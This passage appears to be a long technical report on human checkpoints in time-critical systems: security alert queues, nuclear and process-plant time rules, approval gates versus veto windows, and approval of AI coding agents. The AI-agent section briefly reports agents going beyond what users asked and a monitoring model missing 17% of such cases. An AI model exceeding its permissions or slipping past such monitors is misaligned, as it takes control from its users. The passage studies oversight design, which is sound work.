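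Night shifts cause the opposite problem, too few reviewers for an ordinary number of alerts. At the steady rate, a single reviewer falls behind by 9.6 alerts an hour and leaves a backlog of about 77 after eight hours. Three reviewers starting in the morning need more than five hours to clear it while new alerts keep arriving. Two reviewers would need 32 hours, so some of the backlog would remain when the next night shift began.

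Related alerts arrive together because they have one cause. An attacker may try the same password list on 60 servers, or a faulty update may make hundreds of mail programs send old passwords. If 60 alerts arrive at once and each needs its own review, three available reviewers reach the last one after about 1 hour and 40 minutes. A common approximation for irregular queues multiplies the formula's average wait by (A + S)/2, where A is the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of their mean, and S is the same ratio for handling times. Both are 1 under the formula's assumptions. If bursts raise A to 4, the average wait with two reviewers rises from 21 to about 53 minutes. Later alerts in a burst wait even longer than this average, which includes alerts that arrived in quiet hours.

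A team that reports only its average response time can therefore meet its target while missing the attacks that matter. It should also report the share of alerts it handled before the estimated time of irreversible harm, and the number that nobody opened. If the average covers only closed alerts, leaving the slowest ones unopened makes it look better. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* credits Microsoft and the research firm Omdia with a 2026 finding that security teams never investigate 42% of alerts. Vectra sells products that reduce alert volumes, so it has an interest in a high figure.

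### Time rules in nuclear plants

Designers of nuclear plants have to decide how long a plant must stay safe without operator action. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from the UK nuclear regulator, ONR, sets this period at about 30 minutes. For faults that develop faster than that, safety systems should start automatically and need no human help.

The rule still allows operators to act earlier. They should be able to start a safety system before it starts automatically, or restore one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while a protection signal still requires it. The rule limits what can be relied on in a plant's safety case, so a useful early action by an operator adds a benefit beyond what the case assumes.

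For ONR, the 30 minutes start when the control room indicates that a safety system is needed. The association of western European regulators counts from the initiating event, which leaves operators less time if the indication comes late. Designers then estimate how long operators need to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response. In the safety case, they must use this estimate or 30 minutes, whichever is longer. If the estimate is 10 minutes, the extra 20 are a margin for error. Designers must also show that operators can finish the action while the safety system can still start in time to make the plant safe.

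ONR treats the number as a design principle and acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. Under the rule, designers must provide equipment large enough to cover that period. International guidance gives 60 minutes as an example for actions outside the control room. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks, such as a crane driver stopping the crane after hearing an alarm.

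The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, has a similar history. Designers had often used a "ten-minute rule". *Safety Related Operator Action*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report by Bott and Haas, found no written statement of the rule or basis for it. The first draft of the standard adopted the rule in 1973. The US Atomic Energy Commission voted against that draft, favouring more automation and periods as long as an hour. A 1976 draft allowed operators at least 10 minutes before their first required action in the more frequent, less severe events, and 20 minutes in rarer, more severe ones. It then added time to carry out the action and for the equipment to take effect. The committee recognised that the available data could not justify its numbers, but wanted designers to stop settling the question separately for every plant.

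ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) sets time requirements that a plant must meet before its safety analysis can take credit for an operator's action. In 1995, advisers to the NRC recommended against using this edition to decide which actions to automate, because its technical basis was not available for review (NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17*, 2000). The NRC eventually closed Issue B-17 without new requirements, relying on better training, simulators and emergency procedures. Its earlier cost analysis, summarised in the NRC's *Item B-17*, had assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 actions in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. These assumptions were rough too, but they fit ONR's reasoning about early mistakes.

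The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating, validating and tracking how long manual actions take. A case at the Salem plant in New Jersey shows why such checks matter. In 1996, the plant's owner changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling system to a new water supply, leaving operators 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak. The previously approved design already required more than ten manual actions. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the owner lacked enough evidence that operators could finish in time if one valve failed to close automatically. The owner's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and its analysis had not allowed for the time lost to plausible operator errors.

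A security team could use the same kind of rule with its own number. If its reviewers complete 95% of responses within 80 minutes, the system needs some protection that works without them for at least 80 minutes, such as a second login step.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants often limit how many alarms an operator receives, because an operator who is still working on one alarm cannot respond promptly to the next. The American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, are widely used to set these limits. Both treat about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or 150 a day, as likely to be acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 treats two every ten minutes as roughly the most an operator can manage, and calls more than ten in ten minutes an alarm flood.

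The limits reflect industry experience and judgement about how long an operator needs to detect an alarm, find the relevant display, work out what is wrong, correct it and check the result. EEMUA developed its guide alongside a survey of plants, published in 1998, that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for the UK Health and Safety Executive. The agency had investigated a 1994 refinery explosion in Milford Haven, Wales, where two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it. ISA-18.2 presents its limits as approximate because they depend on the process, the operator's skill and the kind of alarm.

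In the alert system, each of two reviewers receives 10.8 alerts an hour, which is below ISA-18.2's manageable limit of 12, yet the average wait is 21 minutes. At 5 minutes per alert, a reviewer who received 12 an hour would have no free time, and the queue would keep growing. The acceptable rate of 6 an hour would take up half the reviewer's time. An alarm limit is therefore a useful warning sign, but a team can apply it to other work only if the handling times are similar.

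### Takeover times in automated cars

Some automated driving systems let the driver do other things but require them to take over when the system reaches its limits. Designers have to know how far in advance the car should warn the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest review of takeover experiments, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the critical event if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

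Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of cause. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, so experiments that repeat the task may underestimate how long a surprised driver needs. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to warnings with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although this comparison is based on five or fewer studies.

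Drivers also responded more slowly when they had more time. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average, partly because a driver with time to spare can check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. People who respond slowly may therefore have been able to respond faster, but not necessarily well, since several studies found that drivers who were short of time braked or steered dangerously hard. Analysts may behave similarly, so a team that measures a 5-minute review in a quiet week may see different review times and accuracy during a burst.

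An average of 2.72 seconds does not justify giving drivers only 3 seconds. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and about 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure because collisions depend on the slowest drivers, including any who have fallen asleep. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency. The review does support prohibiting drivers from using handheld devices when they may have to take over urgently, and using longer-range sensors to give them more time to react.

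### Attackers and defenders

Security teams estimate the time available from past attacks, because no physical process fixes it. One measure is breakout time, which runs from an attacker's entry until they move to another machine on the network. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Global Incident Response Report* measures the time to a later event, the theft of data. In the fastest quarter of its cases, attackers stole data within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier.

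*M-Trends 2026*, from Google's Mandiant, reports a median of 14 days between an attacker's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. That figure includes attacks that produced no alert, so it doesn't measure how long analysts take to review one, and adding reviewers would not shorten the delay for those attacks. A team that wants to know how much delay its checkpoint adds has to measure the time from alert to action in its own records.

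All three companies sell defence services and benefit if customers believe that attackers are getting faster. Their figures come from their own customers and investigations, which may not resemble a typical university or small business. The fall in both measures of attacker speed is still worth taking seriously because different companies measured different events and found the same trend.

If the alert sounds at entry, the alert system's 30-minute delay with two reviewers uses up all of CrowdStrike's average breakout time, while three reviewers leave about 18 minutes. The margin may be larger for password guessing, since the detector can flag the attempts before any of them succeeds. Many intrusions are faster than the average, so the margin may also be smaller. Breakout can be reversed, but defenders then have to find and clean several machines instead of blocking one address.

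### Ways to shorten the delay

With two reviewers, the queue is the longest part of the delay, so small changes to the workload can have a large effect on the delay. The table compares several remedies, using the same queue formula and starting from an average wait of 21 minutes.

| Remedy | Part it shortens | Average wait in the queue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a third reviewer | Queue | 1.5 minutes | Three more eight-hour shifts a day |
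| Cut alerts by 10% | Queue | 9.5 minutes | The removed alerts may include attacks |
| Prepare context, so a review takes 4 minutes | Context and queue | 4.3 minutes | The prepared facts may be wrong or incomplete |
| Review the most urgent fifth of alerts first | Queue, for urgent alerts | 2.6 minutes for urgent alerts, 26 for the rest | An attack ranked low waits longer |
| Let reviewers change the firewall themselves | Passing on | 21 minutes | More people can make a harmful change |

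Preparing context saves only one minute of work on each alert, but it cuts waiting by nearly 17 minutes because every alert behind it also moves up sooner. Rapid7's *What is Alert Fatigue in the Security Operations Center (SOC)?* describes analysts switching between screens to find out whether events are connected, work that software can often do before the review starts. Rapid7 is also a security vendor, but a team can check the claim by timing its own analysts. Grouping related alerts into one case helps in the same way, especially during bursts.

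A priority queue adds no capacity, so the average wait over all alerts is still 21 minutes. Its value depends on how well it ranks the alerts. If 15 of the 18 daily attacks are in the urgent fifth, the average wait for a real attack falls to about 6.5 minutes, but the three attacks ranked lower wait 26 minutes. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that operators who turn to high-priority tasks too late can make a time-critical system less effective, sometimes catastrophically. They propose software that helps operators direct their attention. This help matters most when the queue is long. With three reviewers, waits are already so short that reordering the alerts changes little.

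None of these remedies makes human review fast enough for emergency braking, for a collision advisory that a pilot has to follow within 5 seconds, or for an attack that can do serious damage in less than the 5 minutes an analyst needs. In such cases the organisation has to let software make the first response. An automatic block takes effect in seconds however long the queue is, but it saves reviewers no work if they still have to check every block afterwards.

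## Approval before the action, a veto window, or review afterwards

An approval gate, a veto window and an after-action review can use the same reviewer, screen and evidence. If the reviewer always answered correctly and at once, all three would have the same result. They differ in what happens when the reviewer answers late, answers wrongly or never answers.

### When the reviewer is silent, slow or wrong

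| The reviewer | Approval gate | Veto window | After-action review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the alert | A real attack continues | The software acts when the window closes, whether the alert is real or false | The action stands, whether it was right or wrong |
| Looks too late | A real attack does more damage first | The veto comes after the action | A wrong action lasts longer |
| Rejects a real alert | The attack continues | The attack continues | The software lifts a correct block, and the attack can resume |
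| Accepts a false alert | The software blocks a harmless user | The software blocks a harmless user | A wrong block stays in place |

A reviewer's mistake does similar damage in all three designs. The position of the checkpoint matters most when the reviewer is slow or doesn't respond, because the default then determines the outcome.

Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

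Attackers can exploit both prior approval and automatic action. If a person must approve each response, an attacker can delay the response to a real alert by setting off hundreds of decoys. If the software acts first, an attacker can deliberately fail fifty logins from a shared gateway, and the software will lock out everyone behind it. Marcio Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), a paper from the training organisation SANS, discusses this kind of manipulation and calls for limits on automatic containment.

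### The choice for one alert

A designer can compare the positions by adding up the expected loss from each, where one unit of loss is roughly an hour of one person's time. The calculation needs the eight values below. The first three come from the alert system, and the rest are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the alert is real | 0.035 |
| h | Share of real alerts that the reviewer passes | 0.85 |
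| f | Share of false alerts that the reviewer passes | 0.1 |
| D | Harm an attack does while the alert waits for approval | 20 |
| H | Harm if nobody ever stops a real attack | 100 |
| W | Cost of a wrongful action that stays in place | 2 |
| w | Cost of a wrongful action that the reviewer soon reverses | 0.2 |
| r | Cost of one review | 0.1 |

Every alert is real or false, and the reviewer passes or rejects it, so there are four possible cases. Without a review, all that matters is whether the alert is real.

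| Case | Probability | Act without review | Approval gate | Act, then review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and the reviewer passes it | ph | 0 | D | 0 |
| Real, and the reviewer rejects it | p(1 − h) | 0 | H | H |
| False, and the reviewer rejects it | (1 − p)(1 − f) | W | 0 | w |
| False, and the reviewer passes it | (1 − p)f | W | W | W |
| Review | Every alert | 0 | r | r |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and cancelling what two designs have in common gives a simple test. Acting with no review beats the approval gate when:

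(1 − p)(1 − f)W < p[hD + (1 − h)H] + r

The left side is the harm the gate prevents by stopping wrongful actions. The right side is the harm done during the wait, the harm from real attacks that the reviewer rejects, and the reviewer's time. With the example's values, the left side is 0.965 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.74 and the right side is 0.035 × (17 + 15) + 0.1 = 1.22, so the gate is better than unreviewed action.

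Acting first and then reviewing beats the gate when:

(1 − p)(1 − f)w < phD

Here the left side is 0.17 and the right side is about 0.6, so acting first is better. H and r do not appear in this test. The severity of an unstopped attack does not affect the choice, because a reviewer who rejects a real alert lets the attack continue in both designs.

| Design | Expected cost per alert |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.50 |
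| Act without review | 1.93 |
| Approval gate | 1.41 |
| Act, then review | 0.99 |

Across 518 alerts, having a person review actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand reduces losses by about 218 units a day. The later review is still worth having because lifting wrongful blocks avoids 1.56 units of loss per alert, while lifting correct blocks by mistake adds 0.53 and the reviewer's time adds 0.1.

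### What would change the answer

The result depends on people being able to reverse the action. If w rises above about 0.69, roughly a third of W, the gate becomes the better choice. For an irreversible action, w equals W, so a later review adds work without preventing any harm.

The number of people affected also matters. Suppose a block cuts off a gateway that two hundred students share, so that w is 40 and W is 400. Acting first is far worse than the gate, but the gate is also a bad choice. The reviewer still approves 10% of false alerts, so the gate's expected loss is about 40 per alert, compared with 3.5 for doing nothing. The team needs a narrower response, such as locking the one account under attack.

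Another assumption is that the reviewer is equally accurate before and after the action. Accuracy could be lower afterwards, because a blocked attacker makes no more login attempts and so leaves less evidence. It could also be higher, because a locked-out student may call, which is evidence that a reviewer approving the block beforehand would never get. Reviewers may also be reluctant to overturn something the software has already done. In the example, acting first remains the better option until the reviewer confirms about 34% of false blocks, up from 10%, or only 73% of correct blocks, down from 85%.

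Faster review reduces both D and w, so it does not necessarily favour the gate. A third reviewer cuts the alert system's total delay from 30 minutes to 10.5. If both costs fall in proportion, the gate costs 1.03 per alert and acting first costs 0.88, excluding the third reviewer's wages. Acting first still has the lower cost, but the choice matters much less. Some harm does not shrink with the delay, however. When the software disconnects a student in the last minute of an exam, the student may lose the exam even if an analyst lifts the block at once.

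The calculation also assumes that somebody reviews every alert. The expected loss from an unreviewed alert is 3.5 if the software must wait for approval and 1.93 if it has already acted. If reviewers miss about a quarter of alerts at random, as an understaffed team might, requiring approval leads to a higher expected loss than acting on every alert with no reviewers. If they miss half, the expected loss is 2.46 with approval beforehand and 1.46 with review afterwards.

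Finally, in the formulas, the action stops the attack immediately. An attacker who switches to a new address in ten seconds loses little from a block, so acting early gains much less than D.

### Why a veto window is hard to set

A veto window limits how long an attack can continue while the reviewer is absent. If nobody is on duty, the example's values give a loss per alert of 2.63 with a 30-minute window, 3.5 with the approval gate, and 1.93 with immediate action. The window does worse than immediate action because the software waits half an hour when nobody is there to veto.

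Even with two reviewers on duty, a 30-minute veto window is often too short. Noticing an alert, gathering context and deciding take about 6 minutes, which leaves at most 24 minutes for the queue, and about a third of alerts wait longer than that. The software would therefore block roughly 160 harmless sources a day before anyone had looked at them, and the expected cost would be 1.81 per alert. Three reviewers would reach nearly all the alerts in time, but this would help little unless an early approval could end the window, because the software would otherwise wait the full 30 minutes before blocking each real attack.

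Air traffic controllers face a related problem when aircraft choose their own routes and the controller steps in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of such a system and studied how they would work under it. They describe a dilemma in which a controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify overruling the aircraft, but one who waits for better evidence has little time left to solve the problem. A longer veto window eases this dilemma, but only by delaying the action.

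### A simulation of automatic containment

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a November 2026 preprint, Canale compared human and automatic responses in a simulated company with 200 employees and computer systems modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own. Over a day and a half, the simulator launched 73 attacks amid ordinary activity that resembled them.

Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert, after a delay that depended on working hours. Under the other, a language model classified each alert. If the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence, the software immediately isolated the person or machine involved. If the model classified an alert as benign, the software closed it. The remaining alerts went to a person.

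Human review contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes and required 6 reviews a day, but it contained 17 attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident.

The faster policy stopped fewer attacks because the model decided both when to act and when to close an alert. The detectors had flagged only 39 of the 73 attacks, so neither policy could stop the others. When Canale tested judgements separately, the model's "benign" verdicts left 12 to 17 of those 39 attacks with no open alert, so no analyst would have seen them. That is about the size of the gap between the policies. The median of 8.9 minutes also excludes these attacks, because each median covers only the attacks that the policy contained.

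The comparison favours the human policy because the simulated reviewer, though slow, is never wrong. If reviewers passed only 85% of real alerts, as in the alert system, they would contain about 27 attacks, still more than 17.

This result is not evidence against acting first and reviewing afterwards. In that design, a person would check each containment, and the software could not dismiss an alert alone. Canale did not test a policy in which the software contains what looks malicious and people review everything else. That might keep most of the speed without missing the attacks that the model misjudged, but it would need far more than 6 reviews a day.

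The share of wrong actions would also be much higher in most real organisations. In the simulation, 57% of alerts were real. If we treat each action as a response to one alert, the software acted on about a third of the real alerts and 6% of the false ones. At the same rates, the alert system would take about 6 correct actions a day and 31 wrong ones. Raising the required confidence to 95% helped only slightly in the simulation. The software then took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrong. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect few people.

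### Experiments on consent and exception

Researchers in aviation and robotics usually call an approval gate "management by consent" and a veto window "management by exception". In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both with manual control in a simulation in which one person supervised up to four drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that consent gave the best performance and situation awareness, and the most trust.

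The advantage may not be reliable. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a second study by Ruff's group found no difference. They also criticise both studies for assigning one level of automation to the whole job. A drone operator navigates, manages weapons and plans the mission, and each of these tasks could be automated to a different level.

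In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell automated the flying in every version and varied only the help with scheduling and weapons. Twelve people, mostly with military, pilot or drone experience, each supervised four simulated drones. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action, using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Operators with this version showed signs of automation bias. No version required the operator's approval before the software acted, so the experiment cannot show whether this would have been safer.

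Workload may explain part of the conflict between studies. Operators must answer every proposal at an approval gate, and Cummings and colleagues warn that this can overwhelm someone supervising several vehicles. They cite experiments in which performance under consent fell sharply as workload rose. With a veto window, operators don't have to answer every proposal, but they still have to pay attention. In the model from *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, operators who managed by exception could handle 36% fewer vehicles once the researchers included the time lost while problems went unnoticed.

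More automation does not always save time either. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which people took longer to choose drone routes with a highly automated aid, because it was imperfect and they spent time checking it. This effect raises r in the inequalities.

Consent also fails if people do not understand what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation would carry out a sound instruction incorrectly. The pilots had to consent before the automation acted, so they could have stopped every error.

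Participants often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the difficulty of predicting what it would do.

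*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a research review, describes a good example of such an unexpected addition. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete every altitude restriction on the descent. Pilots often miss the deletion because they tend to check only the indications they expect to change, and the computer may show it on a page they have no reason to open. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

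An approval screen in the alert system could have the same fault. The prompt "Block this address?" describes only the effect the analyst expects. If the block will also log out 200 students, the screen should show that separately and prominently. Otherwise, the analyst approves the block without knowing its full effect.

### Different checkpoints for different alerts

A team can use different checkpoints for different alerts. The school-network system from Huynh and colleagues divides alerts by risk, limits how long a block lasts and can roll the block back. The time limit and rollback keep w small for the high-risk alerts that the software acts on at once. A language model summarises each case but cannot change the severity, the response plan or the time limit. It writes the summary after containment for a high-risk alert, and before the administrator decides for a medium-risk alert. In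 30 measurements, processing after the alert took about 33 seconds on average, so preparing a summary adds little time to a human review.

The inequalities support this kind of division because p, D and w vary between alerts. A rule could let the software act first when an address belongs to one user and the block expires after 15 minutes, but require approval when many users share the address.

Mixed rules can, however, slow people down. In experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They were faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a heavier workload suggested that people lose track of which arrangement is in force, which can also happen when a system switches between a gate and a veto window.

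### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Cummings and colleagues describe the Patriot system as managed by exception, giving operators about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution. They add that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that operators admitted they lacked training in the system. They interpret the operators' failure to veto as automation bias.

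The British board of inquiry into the Tornado described the human role somewhat differently. It found that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing on the battery's radar, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. On that account, the crew chose to fire rather than merely failing to object. The two descriptions suggest different remedies, but in both the operators depended on the same wrong classification and had little time to question it.

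Nobody can reverse an interception, so review afterwards comes too late. But a real missile may arrive before a careful reviewer has finished, and an approval gate then gives no protection. If we ignore the effort of review and treat losing a friendly aircraft as equal to losing the battery, firing without approval beats a gate this slow only when (1 − p)(1 − f) < p. With f at 0.1, at least 47% of alerts would have to be real. Coalition aircraft greatly outnumbered Iraqi missiles over the battlefield, so the chance that an alert was real depended heavily on how well the system could tell them apart. Better identification or a change in where the battery may fire would help more than adding a few seconds to the veto window.

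### The Baltimore County gun alert

A reviewer can correctly cancel an alert in time and still fail to stop the response. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun-detection camera system flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's safety department reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who reportedly did not know about the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the student, and found no weapon.

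The principal could start the response without waiting for the safety department's review because the alert had also reached her, so the review did not work as an approval gate. Cancelling the alert changed its status but not what she was about to do. A real gate would have sent the alert to the principal only after a reviewer confirmed it. If the designers wanted her to have an early warning, they needed to mark it as unconfirmed and make sure the cancellation reached everyone who had received the warning, including the police.

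The expected-cost formula can include this fault. Suppose a reviewer at the alert system's gate correctly rejects 90% of false alerts, but one rejection in five never reaches whoever carries out the response. The gate then stops only 72% of the false alerts, and its expected cost rises from 1.41 to 1.76. To measure how often rejections are lost, a team has to test the whole path from the cancel button to the response, because measuring the reviewer's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

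### Approving the actions of AI agents

Developers of AI agents face the same choice about when a person should check. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. A person checks the agent's next action instead of an alert. Waiting mostly delays the user, while a wrong action can do a lot of harm if nobody can undo it.

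Coding agents therefore often work freely inside a restricted area and need approval to act outside it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the usual setting for its Codex agent lets it edit files in the user's project but requires approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. The restriction limits the harm from actions taken without approval, so the user has to answer fewer requests.

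Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. It opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

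The same study found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface appeared to be irreversible. If that is right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would rarely interrupt anyone. But Anthropic sells these agents and used its own model to classify the actions. Some irreversible actions also look harmless. For example, an agent that posts a password in a public message can delete the message, but people may already have read the password.

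In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for Claude Code that moves most approvals from the user to software. Edits inside the project go ahead without a check, because the user can see and undo them with version control. A second model examines riskier actions and blocks those that appear dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. After several blocks in a row, the agent stops and asks the user. Anthropic explained that users had been approving 93% of requests anyway. It also reported that the second model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

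This design uses after-action review for reversible edits, an automated gate for riskier actions, and a human gate for repeated conflicts. Its weak point is an irreversible action that the second model wrongly allows, because the user learns of it only afterwards. A user can still require personal approval for deleting a production database or sending money, where a delay of a minute or two is minor compared with the possible loss.

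## What a human check adds to accuracy, and which cases to send

A human check is worth its delay and labour only if the reviewer's decisions improve on the detector's. In the alert system, the reviewer dismisses most of the false alarms but also some alerts for real attacks. The value of this trade-off depends on the base rate of attacks, the detector's threshold and which alerts the reviewer receives.

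### From the base rate to the share of true alerts

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real. If b is the base rate, t the hit rate and a the false-alarm rate, then:

positive predictive value = bt / (bt + (1 − b)a)

In the alert system, bt is 0.0002 × 0.9 = 0.00018, and (1 − b)a is 0.9998 × 0.005, or about 0.005. Dividing 0.00018 by their sum gives 3.5%.

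Using odds makes it easier to extend the same rule to a second step. Before the detector checks an event, the odds that it is an attack are 1 to 4,999. The detector is 180 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless event (90% against 0.5%), so the odds that an alert is real are 180 to 4,999, or about 1 to 28. The reviewer is 8.5 times as likely to pass a real alert as a false one (85% against 10%), which raises the odds to about 1 to 3.3.

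| Each day | Attacks | Harmless events | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| Flagged by the detector | 18 | about 500 | 3.5% |
| Passed by the reviewer | 15.3 | about 50 | 23% |

Each day, the reviewer prevents about 450 wrongful blocks and lets 2.7 flagged attacks through. Even after a 5-minute review, more than three quarters of the blocks hit a harmless source. For half of the blocks to be correct, the reviewer would have to approve only 3% of false alerts instead of 10%.

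Adding a second reviewer with the same error rates reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If both reviewers have to agree before the software blocks an address, and their errors are independent, the software blocks 13 attacks and 5 harmless events each day. The share of blocks that are correct rises to 72%, but the system stops only 65% of all attacks. If one reviewer's agreement is enough, the system stops 88% of attacks but makes 95 wrongful blocks a day.

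### Attacks that the detector missed

For a person working with an automated aid, Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give a general formula for the joint hit rate:

joint hit rate = (aid's hit rate × person's hit rate when the aid flags the case) + (aid's miss rate × person's hit rate when it does not)

In the alert system, nobody reviews unflagged events, so the second part is zero. The joint hit rate is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. A perfect reviewer would raise it to at most 90%, because the detector never flags the other two attacks.

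Those two attacks are among about 99,480 unflagged events, so a random audit has to cover about 50,000 events for each missed attack it finds. That takes about 69 hours at five seconds per event, or more than 500 eight-hour shifts at the five minutes a proper review takes.

A small audit can also be falsely reassuring. If a team checks 1,000 random unflagged events and finds no attacks, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of attacks is 3 in 1,000, which is consistent with almost 300 missed attacks a day. The team could learn more by auditing events just below the threshold, such as addresses with 40 to 49 failed logins, although this would not find attacks that look nothing like password guessing. It could also plant simulated attacks and count how many the detector flags, but this measures the hit rate only for the kinds of attack it plants.

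### Setting a threshold from the base rate

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between hits and false alarms by assuming that every event produces some amount of evidence. Dangerous events produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The theory measures how well a detector separates them by d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

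Here z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. For the alert system's detector, d′ is 1.28 + 2.58, or about 3.86. Raising the threshold leaves d′ unchanged but lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

Raja Parasuraman and Peter Hancock applied this theory to collision warnings for cars in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, eds., 1999). In their example, a very good device with a d′ of 5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would detect more than 99% of impending collisions. But if only one event in 1,000 is an impending collision, 1 alarm in 6 is true. At one event in 10,000, 1 alarm in 50 is true. If the designer then lowers the threshold to detect 99.9% of collisions, only 1 in 286 is true.

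Designers usually first choose the highest false-alarm rate they will tolerate, which gives a minimum threshold. Parasuraman and Hancock also require a minimum share of alarms to be true at the expected base rate. They argue that this share should exceed 50% for people to pay attention to the alarms. For 80% of alarms to be true when one event in 1,000 is dangerous, the device needs a threshold so high that it misses about 7% of impending collisions, according to the theory's formulas.

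The method depends on a base rate that is often uncertain. Parasuraman and Hancock took one estimate from a simulation based on highway traffic in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which gave 173 crashes per million stops by a lead vehicle when drivers had no warning system. At that rate, even if a device caught 99.99% of dangerous events and had a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, only about two in three of its alarms would be true. Parasuraman and Hancock acknowledge that the traffic data already reflect drivers' own efforts to avoid crashes, so nobody knows how often a driver would fail to react.

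If the alert system's designers required half of all alerts to be real, they would have to raise the threshold until the detector caught only about 11 of the 20 attacks, with about 11 false alarms. Nearly half the attacks would go undetected. The requirement makes more sense for a driver, who has no time to check the alarm before reacting, than for an analyst whose job is to check it.

### A detector and a reviewer in series

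The best threshold for a detector depends on what happens after the alert. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automated monitor that alerts a person, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alert. They showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the monitor alone, does not give the best results for the monitor and the person together.

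For example, suppose the university using the alert system will accept at most 50 wrongful blocks a day. The table gives three thresholds for the same detector, assuming its evidence follows normal distributions and the reviewer's error rates stay the same.

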